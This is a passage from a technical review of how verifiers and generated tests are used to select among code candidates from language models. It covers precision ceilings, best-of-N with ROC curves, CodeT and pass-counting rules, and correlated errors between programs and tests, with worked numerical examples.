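In large batches, for a given p, only the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate matters. The lenient checker is 7 times as likely to accept a correct program as a wrong one, and the strict checker is 30 times as likely. In small batches, the true positive rate matters most. A checker that never accepts a wrong program would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − tp)^N, and Iyengar proves that the actual probability differs from this by at most N times f. For the strict checker and ten candidates, the actual probability is 0.45 and the formula gives 0.46.

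Discriminative power, t − f, ranks these two checkers the wrong way round for large batches. It is 0.6 for the lenient one and 0.29 for the strict one. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show how it enters the limit. In the notation used here, and without their extra constraint on how far selection may change the model's output distribution, their result for sampling until the first acceptance amounts to

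a/s − p = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s.

The gain over an unfiltered candidate is proportional to discriminative power and inversely proportional to s, the share of candidates the checker accepts. The strict checker has about half the discriminative power but accepts less than a third as many candidates, so its gain is larger. The main score in VerifierBench is discriminative power, so its ranking of scripts may differ from a ranking by how well they would choose among many candidates.

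The sign of t − f still matters at any batch size. If t < f, the checker is misleading and its ceiling lies below p. With t = 0.2, f = 0.3 and p = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.14, so selecting with this checker would do worse than picking a candidate at random, even after a million samples.

### A single attempt

With one candidate, both checkers in the example do worse than no checker. The unfiltered candidate is correct with probability 0.2, and a checker can only lower this by rejecting the candidate when it is correct. For N = 1, the formula gives tp, which is never more than p. The lenient checker becomes worth using at two candidates and the strict one at four.

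Iyengar found this loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks in which an agent must fix an issue in a real code repository. The data are one agent's 22 recorded attempts at each of 492 issues, and the checker is a language model that reads a patch and estimates the probability that it is correct. Unfiltered single attempts resolved 32.5% of the issues. When the selector returned only patches with a probability of at least 0.5, this fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. With more attempts, Iyengar's planner, a method that chooses settings from a small labelled sample, switched to a lenient threshold at two attempts and a stricter one from four attempts onward.

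In this comparison, returning nothing counts as no better than returning a wrong patch. A user who would rather have no patch than a wrong one might still prefer the filter.

### Why an average rate misleads

The rates in the formula belong to one checker on one task, but studies usually report averages over many tasks. Suppose that none of the checkers accepts a wrong program and that, on average, they accept two thirds of the correct ones. This average could come from checkers that each accept two thirds of the correct programs for their task. It could also come from a mixture in which two thirds of the checkers accept every correct program and the rest are all-reject. With p = 0.2 on every task, the success rates are:

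| Candidates sampled | Each accepts two thirds | One third reject everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

A test with one candidate per task couldn't distinguish a checker that sometimes rejects correct programs from one that rejects every program. With many candidates, occasional false rejections stop mattering, but a checker that rejects everything still accepts no correct program, so success can't rise above two thirds.

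GPT-6-astra's scripts show that the mixture is the realistic case. In the low-effort run by Yin and colleagues, the scripts accepted on average 64% of correct programs and 5% of incorrect ones, which would give a ceiling of 76% at p = 0.2. But a third of the scripts rejected every program. The rest, with rates of about 97% and 8%, have a ceiling of 75% on their two thirds of the tasks, so the overall ceiling is about 50%. This figure illustrates the size of the error from using average rates. It is not a forecast, because it depends on the assumed p and VerifierBench's hidden attempts are not random samples from one model.

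The selector can recover some of this loss by choosing from all the candidates when the checker accepts none. Mukherjee and colleagues analyse a rule of this kind for fixed batches, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, also return to the full pool when a judge rejects every answer. In the GPT-6-astra example, this fallback would raise the ceiling from 50% to about 57%, because one in five candidates is correct. It also removes the loss at N = 1, since the selector returns the only candidate whatever the verdict.

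False acceptances are also spread unevenly across problems. On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests and compared the results with the full test suites. For most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but for a few problems many did. The chance of a correct candidate also varies by task, as the earlier HumanEval coverage figures showed. To get a reliable average, one has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

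### The limit on weaker models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan first set out the precision limit for repeated sampling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (2024). At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues tried this on HumanEval, with the benchmark's original tests as the checker. They then ran the accepted programs on HumanEval+, which adds many hidden tests, to find out which were correct. They used at least 200 programs per task and model, and repeated the experiment on MBPP with at least 50.

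Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct (a/s in the notation above) was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate (p), so no amount of sampling could close the gap.

The poorer tests were largely responsible. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and the differences between models were larger on those tasks. Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the wrong programs that had passed. One was meant to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it converted decimals to whole numbers, and the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another sorted number words but dropped repeats, as candidate 4 did in the earlier sorting example.

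This experiment used human-written tests, and the researchers excluded tasks on which a program failed the original tests but passed the extended ones. The checker therefore had no false rejections. The researchers considered false rejections a smaller problem because one can always sample more programs. They mentioned that a checker might reject every correct solution, but thought it unclear whether this happens in practice. The scripts in VerifierBench that reject every solution show that it does, at least for model-written checkers on agent tasks.

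### When wrong answers have a cost

According to the formula, more samples never reduce success, though they may stop increasing it. More samples can still lower the average reward if a wrong program does harm, for example by introducing a bug that someone has to find later. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct returned program a value of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and no program a value of 0. They shuffled the 200 programs per task 1,000 times and measured the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts, ignoring the cost of computing. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero.

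A program accepted on the hundredth attempt is more likely to be wrong than one accepted on the first, even though each attempt is a fresh sample from the same model. Easy tasks usually get an accepted program early, so the tasks still without one after many attempts are mostly hard ones, on which a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model that has two kinds of task. With their values for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working this through for the first three attempts gives:

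| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Chance that an accepted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2, after one rejection | 17% | 58% |
| 3, after two rejections | 3% | 42% |

If returning a wrong program does as much harm as returning a correct one does good, the system should return an accepted program only when it is more likely right than wrong, so it should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program does four times as much harm, an accepted program must be at least 80% likely to be correct, and only one accepted on the first attempt meets that threshold.

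The best limit on the number of attempts varied a lot between real models when the cost was low. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those accepted rose steeply with more attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models, so more attempts were worthwhile. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

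The term "false positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Stroebl and colleagues use it for the probability that an accepted program is wrong, which equals one minus the precision and is higher for weaker models. Iyengar uses it for f, the probability that the checker accepts a wrong program, and finds that f is higher for stronger models.

The data for f also come from HumanEval, with the original tests as the checker and HumanEval+ as the standard of correctness. Across 17 models, f correlated almost perfectly with the models' success rates, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but that result concerns a different quantity, which falls as success rates rise.

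Both results can hold at once because precision also depends on how many programs are wrong to begin with. Combine the two measured values of f with invented success rates of 10% and 90%, and suppose that the tests accept every correct program:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs among all candidates | 10% | 90% |
| Wrong programs that pass the tests | 1.5% | 31% |
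| Accepted programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests about 20 times as often, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The likely reason f rises is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's tend to fail only on unusual ones, which a small test suite may not include.

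Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in judges that read answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. They used 15 models both as writers and as judges. As the writers became stronger, the judges caught fewer of their errors. Harder questions mostly lowered the true positive rate, the share of correct answers that the judges recognised as correct. Hard tasks therefore make selection difficult in two ways, since correct candidates are rare and the judge rejects a larger share of them.

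This pattern can help a weaker model catch up. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering shrank the gap in success between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B by 75.7%. Stroebl and colleagues' conclusion therefore doesn't apply to all weak models. The highest success rate a weak model can reach depends on whether its errors are easy enough to catch to offset how common they are, and on HumanEval they often weren't.

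If a checker returns a score, setting a separate threshold for each model that writes programs can keep a stronger model's wrong programs from passing more often than a weaker model's. Iyengar compared answers from two Llama models, scored by 19 reward models. When both Llamas had the same threshold, the stronger one's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set each Llama's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. A pass/fail test has no threshold to adjust. With either kind of checker, error rates measured on one model's programs may be wrong for programs from that model's successor.

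### Choosing the highest score

Many systems return the candidate with the highest score, a method usually called best-of-N. The score might be a reward model's output or the number of tests passed, as in the most-passes rule. If the only score is one checker's pass or fail, best-of-N picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all of them if the checker rejects every one. It therefore needs no separate fallback, and a checker that rejects every candidate gives the same result as choosing at random without a checker.

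With finer scores, the winner in a large batch comes from the very top of the range. Iyengar proves that success then approaches the precision of the highest score that candidates can get. This can be much lower than the average precision of all the candidates that a threshold would accept. Consider a score with three levels and p = 0.2 again:

| Score | Correct candidates, share of all | Wrong candidates, share of all | Precision |
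|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 3% | 40% |
| Middle | 14% | 5% | 74% |
| Low | 4% | 72% | 5% |

The score is useful overall, but some wrong candidates get a high score, perhaps because they exploit a gap in the tests. With ten candidates, best-of-N succeeds 56% of the time, mostly by returning candidates with a middle score. With a hundred candidates, at least one almost always has a high score, and the success rate falls to 40%. A selector that chose at random among the candidates with high or middle scores would approach a 67% success rate.

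Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, connect best-of-N to the ROC curve, a standard way to describe a score. Each possible threshold gives one true positive rate and one false positive rate, and the curve shows t as a function of f for all thresholds. It starts near the origin, where the threshold is so strict that almost nothing passes, and ends where everything passes. Let

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)),

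which is the probability that a random candidate scores below the threshold with false positive rate f. A wrong candidate at that threshold wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability ψ(f)^(N−1). Adding up over all N candidates and all thresholds gives the chance that a wrong candidate wins, and therefore

success = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(f)^(N−1) df, with f running from 0 to 1.

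As N grows, success depends only on the start of the curve and approaches pm/(pm + 1 − p), where m is the curve's slope at the origin. This is the precision ceiling with m in place of t/f. If some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, the curve starts above zero and success approaches 1.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that more samples can reduce success only if the curve is not concave, meaning that it gets steeper somewhere after the start. The three-level score's curve does this, with its slope rising from 2.7 for the high scores to 11.2 for the middle ones. If the curve is concave, sampling until a candidate passes a fixed threshold does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, and the two methods' success rates converge as that number grows.

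When a checker chooses among a software agent's attempts by score, one wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to lose the task. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to choose among up to 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. Their final model raised one agent's success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%. But versions trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of attempts grew, which the researchers attribute to unfamiliar attempts in larger batches. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three scoring models on the same benchmark. The success rate was 55.0% with one attempt. With eight attempts, the paper's own model raised it to 68.2%, while two older models raised it to 59.4% and 59.6%.

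The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of the curve, can miss these differences. It is the probability that a random correct candidate scores higher than a random wrong one. In Shum and colleagues' results, two reward models improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, although their areas differed by 0.095. One reason may be that they computed the area over attempts at all tasks together. A model can increase that area by giving higher scores to attempts at easier tasks, which doesn't help to choose between attempts at the same task. For a different scoring model, Iyengar measured an area of 0.79 across tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

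Whether best-of-N beats a threshold depends on the score. On SWE-bench Verified with 16 attempts, Iyengar found that best-of-N beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points. Results were mixed for Weaver, which combines many weak judges and reward models into one score. On a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

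A small trial isn't enough to tell which score is better for large batches. The success rate of best-of-two depends only on p and the area under the curve, while the limit for large N depends on the slope at the origin, and curves with the same area can have very different slopes there. Dorner and colleagues compared several judging models on Qwen3-1.7B's answers to one school mathematics problem. The results were almost identical with up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole set of such problems, a small and a large Qwen3 judge were equally good with few samples, but there was a noticeable gap with more. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the curve, any results up to a given N are compatible with eventual success rates close to 0 or close to 1.

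## When many checkers vote, when does the wrong program win?

Most systems run many checkers on each candidate, often a hundred or more short tests. One checker that rejects every correct program does less damage, because the others can outvote it. But the selector has to combine conflicting results, and a wrong program can win if it passes faulty checkers that the correct programs fail.

### Four programs and five tests

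The earlier addition example by Chen, Hong and colleagues shows how the wrong program can win. Correct programs fail tests 4 and 5 because the expected outputs of those tests are wrong.

| Program | Correct? | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) | Passes | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
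| C | no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The most-passes rule picks program C, which loses one point on the first test but gains two on the wrong tests. CodeT multiplies group size by tests passed, so it picks A or B.

CodeT gets this right only because there are two correct programs. Without B, A would score 3 and C would win with 4. When no two programs have the same row, CodeT picks the one with the most passes.

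### Counting passes

Chen, Hong and colleagues analyse both rules with a simple probability model. All correct programs behave alike. A checker is right if they pass it and wrong if they fail it. Suppose there are R right checkers and W wrong ones. A correct program then passes exactly R checkers. A wrong program passes each right checker with probability u and each wrong checker with probability v, independently of its other results. On average it passes uR + vW checkers, which is fewer than R if

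vW < (1 − u)R.

In words, a wrong program must gain less from the wrong checkers than it loses on the right ones. When R and W are both large, the probability that it passes at least R checkers is about

Φ( (vW − (1 − u)R) / √(u(1 − u)R + v(1 − v)W) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If u is less than 1, adding right checkers provably makes the probability of an error shrink exponentially towards zero. But adding wrong programs also provably makes the probability that they all pass fewer than R checkers shrink exponentially. Each new wrong program is another chance for one to pass many checkers by luck, and the selector picks the program that passes the most. Adding correct programs doesn't offset this, because they all pass the same R checkers.

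Chen, Hong and colleagues found that about 30% of the tests written by CodeGen, an early open code model, were right, with u about 0.4 and v about 0.1. With 30 tests, nine of them right, a correct program passes nine and a wrong one passes 5.7 on average. Under the probability model, a wrong program passes ten or more about 3.5% of the time. If eight out of ten candidates are wrong, at least one of them beats the correct programs in about a quarter of cases. If 80 out of 100 are wrong, this happens 94% of the time, although the share of correct programs is the same.

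### When the biggest group is wrong

CodeT protects against a single lucky program, because a program with an unusual row forms a group of one while the group of correct programs grows with the batch. But it can fail if many wrong programs have the same row. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, and suppose that a share w of all candidates forms one wrong group whose members pass G checkers. With N candidates, the two scores are about NpR and NwG. For a fixed set of checkers, Chen, Hong and colleagues prove that as N grows,

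- the probability that this wrong group outscores the correct one goes to 0 if pR > wG, and
- it goes to 1 if pR < wG.

Suppose 10% of the candidates are correct and pass six checkers, while 15% make the same mistake and pass five. Per 100 candidates, the correct group scores about 60 and the wrong group about 75. The wrong group scores higher roughly 70% of the time with 100 candidates and 96% with 1,000. If 20% of the candidates are correct, the wrong group scores higher only about 8% of the time with 100 candidates and almost never with 1,000. More sampling therefore makes CodeT more likely to choose whichever group has the higher expected score.

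The condition is easier to meet than it looks if wrong programs fail independently, because they then scatter over a huge number of different rows and no group of wrong programs gets large. With CodeGen's values and 30 tests, CodeT would succeed in the long run even if only one program in 10,000 were correct. When CodeT fails on a large batch with many checkers, it is probably because wrong programs share mistakes, a possibility the model leaves out.

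### What happened with real programs

Chen, Hong and colleagues compared the rules on problems for which a model had written both correct and wrong programs. The same model wrote 100 programs and 100 tests per problem on HumanEval, and 50 of each on APPS, a larger set of problems at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each rule returned a correct program.

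| Problems and model | Random choice | Most passes | Group size alone | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, CodeGen | 32.5 | 28.6 | 44.8 | 51.5 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek-Coder | 65.3 | 58.2 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 55.0 | 71.7 |
| APPS competition level, code-davinci-002 | 7.9 | 16.8 | 3.1 | 17.3 |

In the first two rows, counting passes did worse than picking a program at random. With DeepSeek-Coder, the whole loss came from problems on which at least half of the programs were correct. On the harder problems, counting did better than random choice (33.7% against 24.7%). Random choice is usually right on an easy problem, but counting can pick a wrong program because a few programs that pass incorrect tests can outscore a large correct majority.

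On the competition problems, choosing the largest group did worse than chance because few programs were correct, so the largest group was usually a wrong one. CodeT did slightly better than counting over all these problems, but slightly worse on those where fewer than half of the programs were correct (16.0% against 16.2%). B4, the paper's proposed rule, did better than both.

Neither counting passes nor CodeT is better in general. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared them on about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem, all written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. Counting passes solved more of HumanEval (80.5% versus 78.0%), but CodeT solved more of MBPP (71.9% versus 68.6%). Misleading tests were more common on MBPP, which may be why counting did worse than CodeT there.

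### Three kinds of vote

To explain when counting works, Sun and colleagues look at one correct and one wrong program at a time. A checker's vote on this pair is

- informative (+1) if the correct program passes and the wrong one fails,
- uninformative (0) if both pass or both fail, and
- misleading (−1) if the wrong program passes and the correct one fails.

The difference between the two programs' pass counts is the sum of these votes. A checker's average vote over all such pairs is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, in other words its discriminative power. For the five tests above, this gives:

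| Test | Expected output | True positive rate | False positive rate | Discriminative power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | wrong | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The values add up to zero. The wrong programs pass three tests on average, as many as the correct ones, and program C wins because it passes more than the average wrong program.

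Test 3 is right, but every program passes it, so it adds one point to every count and doesn't change the ranking. Sun and colleagues remove such tests before they start. With CodeT, however, these tests can change which program is chosen. Suppose two correct programs pass three tests, and three wrong programs with identical rows pass one. CodeT prefers the correct pair, because 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 1 = 3. After adding four tests that every program passes, the scores are 2 × 7 = 14 and 3 × 5 = 15, and CodeT returns a wrong program. Adding more such tests brings CodeT closer to choosing by group size alone.

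Generated tests are often close to this extreme. Menet and colleagues examined 261,566 tests that a Qwen3 model wrote for three benchmarks. Only 0.06% of the tests asserted something that is always true, and programs failed 37% of the time on average. But the tests fell mostly into two clusters, those that most programs passed and those that most programs failed. They suggest that the second cluster covers edge cases. Tests with a wrong expected output would also end up there, and the two kinds can't be told apart by failure rate alone.

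A checker that rejects some correct programs can still be useful. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to a target, and a test accepts only one of several valid pairs. If 60% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones return that pair, the test's discriminative power is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Another checker only requires both numbers to come from the list. It accepts every correct program and 90% of wrong ones, so its discriminative power is 0.1. The faulty test is therefore better for choosing a program. Sun and colleagues object to filters that try to discard every incorrect test because they also discard tests like this one.

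Such a test can't exist in the model of Chen, Hong and colleagues, where all correct programs behave alike. Correct programs therefore either all pass a checker or all fail it, and a checker they all fail can't have positive discriminative power. Partly wrong checkers help only when correct programs behave differently from each other, for example because a task has several right answers.

### More checkers of the same quality

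Sun and colleagues also derive a guarantee for counting passes, in which every checker has equal weight. Let m be the number of checkers and d their average discriminative power. A correct program then leads a wrong one by md passes on average. Each vote lies between −1 and +1. If d is positive and the votes are independent once one knows which programs are correct, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) puts the probability that the wrong program catches up at no more than exp(−md²/2). With n wrong candidates, the probability that any of them does so is at most n times as large, which gives

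success ≥ 1 − n × exp(−md²/2).

Checkers can meet the condition even if most are wrong. With the values measured for CodeGen, a right test has a discriminative power of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a wrong one has 0 − 0.1 = −0.1. Since 30% of the tests are right, the average is 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11.

However, a small positive average requires many checkers. To guarantee 90% success, the bound requires about 720 tests of this quality for eight wrong candidates and about 1,100 for 80, so ten times as many wrong programs require only about 50% more tests. Test quality matters more because the bound depends on the square of the average discriminative power. Doubling that average would cut the number of tests required to a quarter, or about 180 for eight wrong candidates. Fewer tests may be enough, since the inequality allows for the worst case. But near-copies of existing tests would break the independence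 assumption and add much less than the bound implies.

If the average is negative, adding checkers makes a wrong program increasingly certain to win, because the wrong programs' average lead grows in proportion to m while random variation grows only with the square root of m. If the average is exactly zero, as in the five-test example, extra checkers favour neither side on average.

The average discriminative power of a problem's tests is sometimes negative. Among MBPP problems with both correct and wrong programs, Sun and colleagues found 52 where the average was zero or below. Counting passes solved fewer than nine of these, and a version of their method that weights tests unequally solved 16. Across all MBPP problems with both kinds of program, about 26% of the tests that separated any programs were misleading, compared with about 19% on HumanEval. The worst MBPP tests, with a discriminative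 power of around −0.9, lowered the counting rule's success rate by 5.6 percentage points.

### Similar instead of identical behaviour

CodeT and other grouping rules put two programs in the same group only if they get the same result on every checker. A single odd test can therefore separate two correct programs, perhaps because it uses an input that the task excludes. Menet and colleagues compare these "hard" rules with "soft" ones that give credit for partial agreement. In soft grouping, a program's score is the share of tests on which its result matches a given program's result, averaged over every program in the batch, including itself.

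In the four-program example, A and B agree with each other on all five tests and with each wrong program on two. Each has a soft score of 0.7, while C and D have 0.6, so the soft rule chooses correctly. Without B, A would drop to 0.6, while C and D would rise to 0.67 because C and D agree with each other on three tests. The soft rule would then choose a wrong program. Under the hard rule, the three remaining programs would tie because they all differ. Counting partial agreement raises the scores of correct programs that differ slightly, but also of wrong programs with similar faults.

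Menet and colleagues prove that the soft measure is much less noisy. Suppose that two programs agree on a share μ of all the tests that the model might write, and that the selector samples m of them. The soft measure is the share of sampled tests on which they agree. The hard measure is 1 if they agree on all m and 0 otherwise, so it equals 1 with probability μ^m. Define the signal-to-noise ratio as the squared mean divided by the variance. It is then

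- mμ/(1 − μ) for the soft measure, and
- μ^m/(1 − μ^m) for the hard one.

The first ratio is always at least m² times the second. For two programs that agree on 90% of tests and a sample of ten, the first ratio is 90 and the second is about 0.5.

A score is useful for choosing programs if the scores of correct and wrong programs differ by more than the noise. Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily make a score better, since a rule that gave every program the same score would have no noise but would be useless. The theorem concerns only how reliably one can measure the similarity of two programs.

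In the experiments, the soft rules usually did better, but often only slightly. For each task, a model wrote ten programs and ten test suites of several tests each. On 148 hard tasks that use software libraries, soft grouping raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 29.3% to 29.7%, a difference no larger than the standard error. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate rose from 36.0% to 36.8%. On 143 quantum programming tasks, Qwen3-235B reached 55.0% with either kind of grouping.

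Menet and colleagues also tried both versions of counting passes. The hard version counts only the test suites that a program passes in full, while the soft version counts every test passed. The hard version solved 61.4% of the quantum tasks and the soft version solved 63.2%, so choosing between counting and grouping mattered more than choosing between soft and hard. This fits the earlier analysis, because ten programs are a small batch for finding agreement, while ten suites contain enough tests for counting to work.

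The noise results are harder to interpret. For counting with Qwen3-235B, the soft scores had a signal-to-noise ratio about 19 to 108 times that of the hard scores, but the hard scores agreed slightly better with the true ranking of the programs in all six comparisons that Menet and colleagues report. They attribute the soft rule's higher success to its lower noise. Ties may also contribute. If no program passes any suite in full, the hard rule must choose at random, while the soft rule can still prefer the program that failed only one test.

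### All of the checkers, or most of them?

A selector that accepts only programs that pass every checker is in trouble as soon as one checker is wrong. Suppose that each of ten checkers has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and that correct programs all behave alike. All ten checkers are right on only 35% of tasks, and on the other 65% the rule rejects every correct program. Accepting programs that pass at least seven of the ten solves most of this, but the cost depends on how well the checkers catch wrong programs:

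| Required passes | Tasks where correct programs pass | Wrong programs that pass, weak checkers | Wrong programs that pass, strong checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 35% | 11% | under 0.001% |
| At least seven | 99% | 88% | 1% |

Here a wrong program has an 80% chance of passing each weak checker and a 30% chance of passing each strong one. With strong checkers, the looser rule accepts most of the correct programs that the stricter rule rejects, and few additional wrong ones. With weak checkers, it accepts nearly every program.

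Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, found the same pattern when they used generated tests to choose training examples. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, programs and tests. The researchers tried thresholds from 10% to 100%. For each one, they kept the programs that passed at least that share of their tests and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of them, along with a fixed set of other data. In most programming languages, the trained model did best with a threshold between 60% and 80%.

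The effect of lowering the threshold from 100% to 70% depended on the tests. With tests the model had written from the problem description alone, it lowered the score on LBPP, a relatively difficult benchmark, by half a point. A second set of tests came from a prompt that also included a candidate program and the first tests, with instructions to cover edge cases and untested logic. With these tests, the lower threshold raised the score by about one point.

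In a separate experiment that required programs to pass every test, Gureja and colleagues varied the number of tests from one to four. Using two tests gave a model about three points better than using one, but using three or four gave a worse model. The stricter filters removed more of the hard problems. A check of 300 Python programs against tests by human experts showed why a strict rule can discard so much. Of the programs that had failed the generated tests, 49% passed the tests by junior experts.

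These thresholds don't carry over directly to choosing one program for a user. Part of the gain may come from keeping hard problems in the training data. In another of their experiments, a mix with more hard problems improved the trained model by six points, even with a threshold of only 60%. A selector can't change the task, and a partly wrong program may be a useful training example, but it is still a wrong answer for the user. Correctness also mattered in training. On a fixed set of problems, training on programs that passed an average of 85% of their tests produced a model three points better than training on programs that passed 5%.

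A selector also doesn't have to fix a threshold in advance. It can choose a candidate that passes the most checkers, which amounts to lowering the threshold until at least one candidate meets it. This keeps one wrong checker from ruling out every correct program, but it also returns a program even when the top candidate passes only three of ten checkers.

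## What if checkers and programs make the same mistake?

So far, a wrong program has won a vote mostly by luck, because it happened to pass some faulty tests. It can also win systematically, if the same misunderstanding produced both the program and the tests. Take the earlier task of removing the numbers that have duplicates from a list, which could mean removing every copy, as the programmer intended, or keeping one. Suppose a model adopts the second reading 70% of the time, both when it writes programs and when it writes tests, and makes no other mistakes. If every test input contains a repeat, ten programs and ten tests would typically give this result:

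| Reading | Programs | Tests each program passes | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every copy (intended) | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Keep one copy | 7 | 7 | 49 |

Counting passes, choosing the largest group and CodeT all return a wrong program, and more sampling makes this more certain. The pass matrix would be the same if the programmer had wanted to keep one copy, so no rule that uses only the verdicts can be right in both cases.

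The programs and tests in this example are independent samples, as CodeT assumes, because the model writes each one without seeing the others. But the example violates CodeT's other assumption, that wrong programs rarely agree. In *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe wrong programs and faulty tests that confirm each other as a "logical closed loop". Their method, like MBR-Exec, compares the programs' outputs with each other and ignores the tests' expected outputs. This helps when only the tests are wrong, but here the seven programs that agree would normally still outweigh the other three.

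### Separate authors, common failures

Before language models existed, engineers already hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and returns the majority output. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating an output as correct whenever the two agreed.

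Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once.

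In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 models, five agent tools and three programming languages. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and they computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in tools from different vendors. A tempting shortcut is therefore enough to cause a shared error, even when the specification is unambiguous. Ambiguity did cause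 some other failures, in conditions where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But the other trios failed on 416 inputs on average, and at most 419. Voting removed isolated failures, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times, but not the failures that programs shared.

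### How similar are different models' mistakes?

An obvious remedy is to have a different model write the checkers. The available measurements suggest that this helps only in part.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems in five programming languages. Each problem has a precise description and one correct behaviour, which leaves little room for ambiguity. Even so, a majority vote among three or five programs achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, this fell to 27% for three programs and 24% for five. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution barely changed how much the failures overlapped.

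The overlap was larger on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. Some of the overlap may arise because some tests are harder than others, since the estimate for independent failures treats all tests within a category as equally difficult. But when Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty programs, they found that even those that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

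Studies of other tasks also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often if the models had the same developer or architecture, or if both were accurate. In the code study, however, stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures. The results don't strictly conflict, because the first study compares wrong answers and the code study compares failed tests, but they leave open whether better models will be more or less useful for checking each other.

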